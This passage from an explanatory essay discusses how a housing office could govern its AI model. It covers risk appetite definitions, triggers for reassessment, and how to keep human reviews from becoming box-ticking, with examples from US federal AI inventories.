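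The toolkit does give teams a way to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, which a gate needs. Senior leaders set a risk appetite on a five-step scale from "averse" to "eager", separately for categories such as fairness and security, and the department's board ideally approves it. According to the guidance, teams without clear and measurable levels will keep running into obstacles, and innovation will suffer. But CDDO's sample definitions are vague. For example, the "cautious" level for fairness allows projects with "little chance of significant unfair impact" if the benefits outweigh the risk. To use that definition at a gate, the housing office would have to specify what meets it. It might require that, in a test on 200 closed applications, the assistant ranks large families no lower than experienced clerks did.

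Stage names such as alpha and beta are less helpful for deciding when to reassess a prototype that takes two weeks to build, because colleagues may depend on it before anyone has declared a stage finished. The office could instead reassess before events that expose people to new harm, such as the first time the assistant has a real user, handles a private file, sends a message to the public or influences a decision about someone. Reassessment would then be due even if the team still called the assistant a pilot.

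### Do reviews become box-ticking?

People who have to do many reviews may fill in the forms without thinking, as some of the Dutch security specialists warned about compulsory threat modeling. The US deadline provides some evidence of this. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring plan was unfinished and the independent review incomplete. Someone had evidently filled in the fields for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool without making them agree, because the Department of Energy listed the tool as not high-impact, yet it had a waiver from independent review that only a high-impact tool would need.

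False alarms also take time away from useful work. The housing office might spend 152 hours on them, enough to check about 3,000 of the assistant's answers at three minutes each. If the reviews are perfunctory, the checking would help applicants more.

Even a badly completed form leaves evidence. FedScoop could compare NASA's statement with the agency's inventory only because OMB requires agencies to publish their inventories. Such evidence helps if someone outside the organization reads it, which is likely for a federal agency but less likely for a housing office. A housing office could get the same scrutiny by sending a copy of its form to the city's auditor or a tenants' group.

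A better reply is to do fewer reviews and check whether they change anything. In the example, about 14 reviews a year should include four that concern harmful changes. If each review had a 30% chance of finding a problem, the chance that all 14 would find nothing would be less than 1%. So if a year passes without a refused permission, rewritten instruction or extra test, the office should suspect that its triggers are poorly chosen or that its reviewers are approving everything. However, the estimate of five harmful changes in 100 is a guess, and a year without such responses could also mean that the guess was too high.

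The office could test the form by adding a fictitious change with a known fault to the queue, such as a mailbox connection that also opens the homelessness team's messages. If the reviewer approves it, the form isn't working. Doing this twice a year would take a few hours, and IT would have to make sure nobody could switch the connection on.

The objection is strongest against long questionnaires on fixed dates about systems that haven't changed. It is weaker against a ten-minute form about what a system can read and whom it can write to, because those facts are easy to check and a wrong answer can expose someone's address. For a tool that only searches public policy documents, the office could reasonably drop the quarterly reviews after a year without changes and keep just the triggers and the Monday test.
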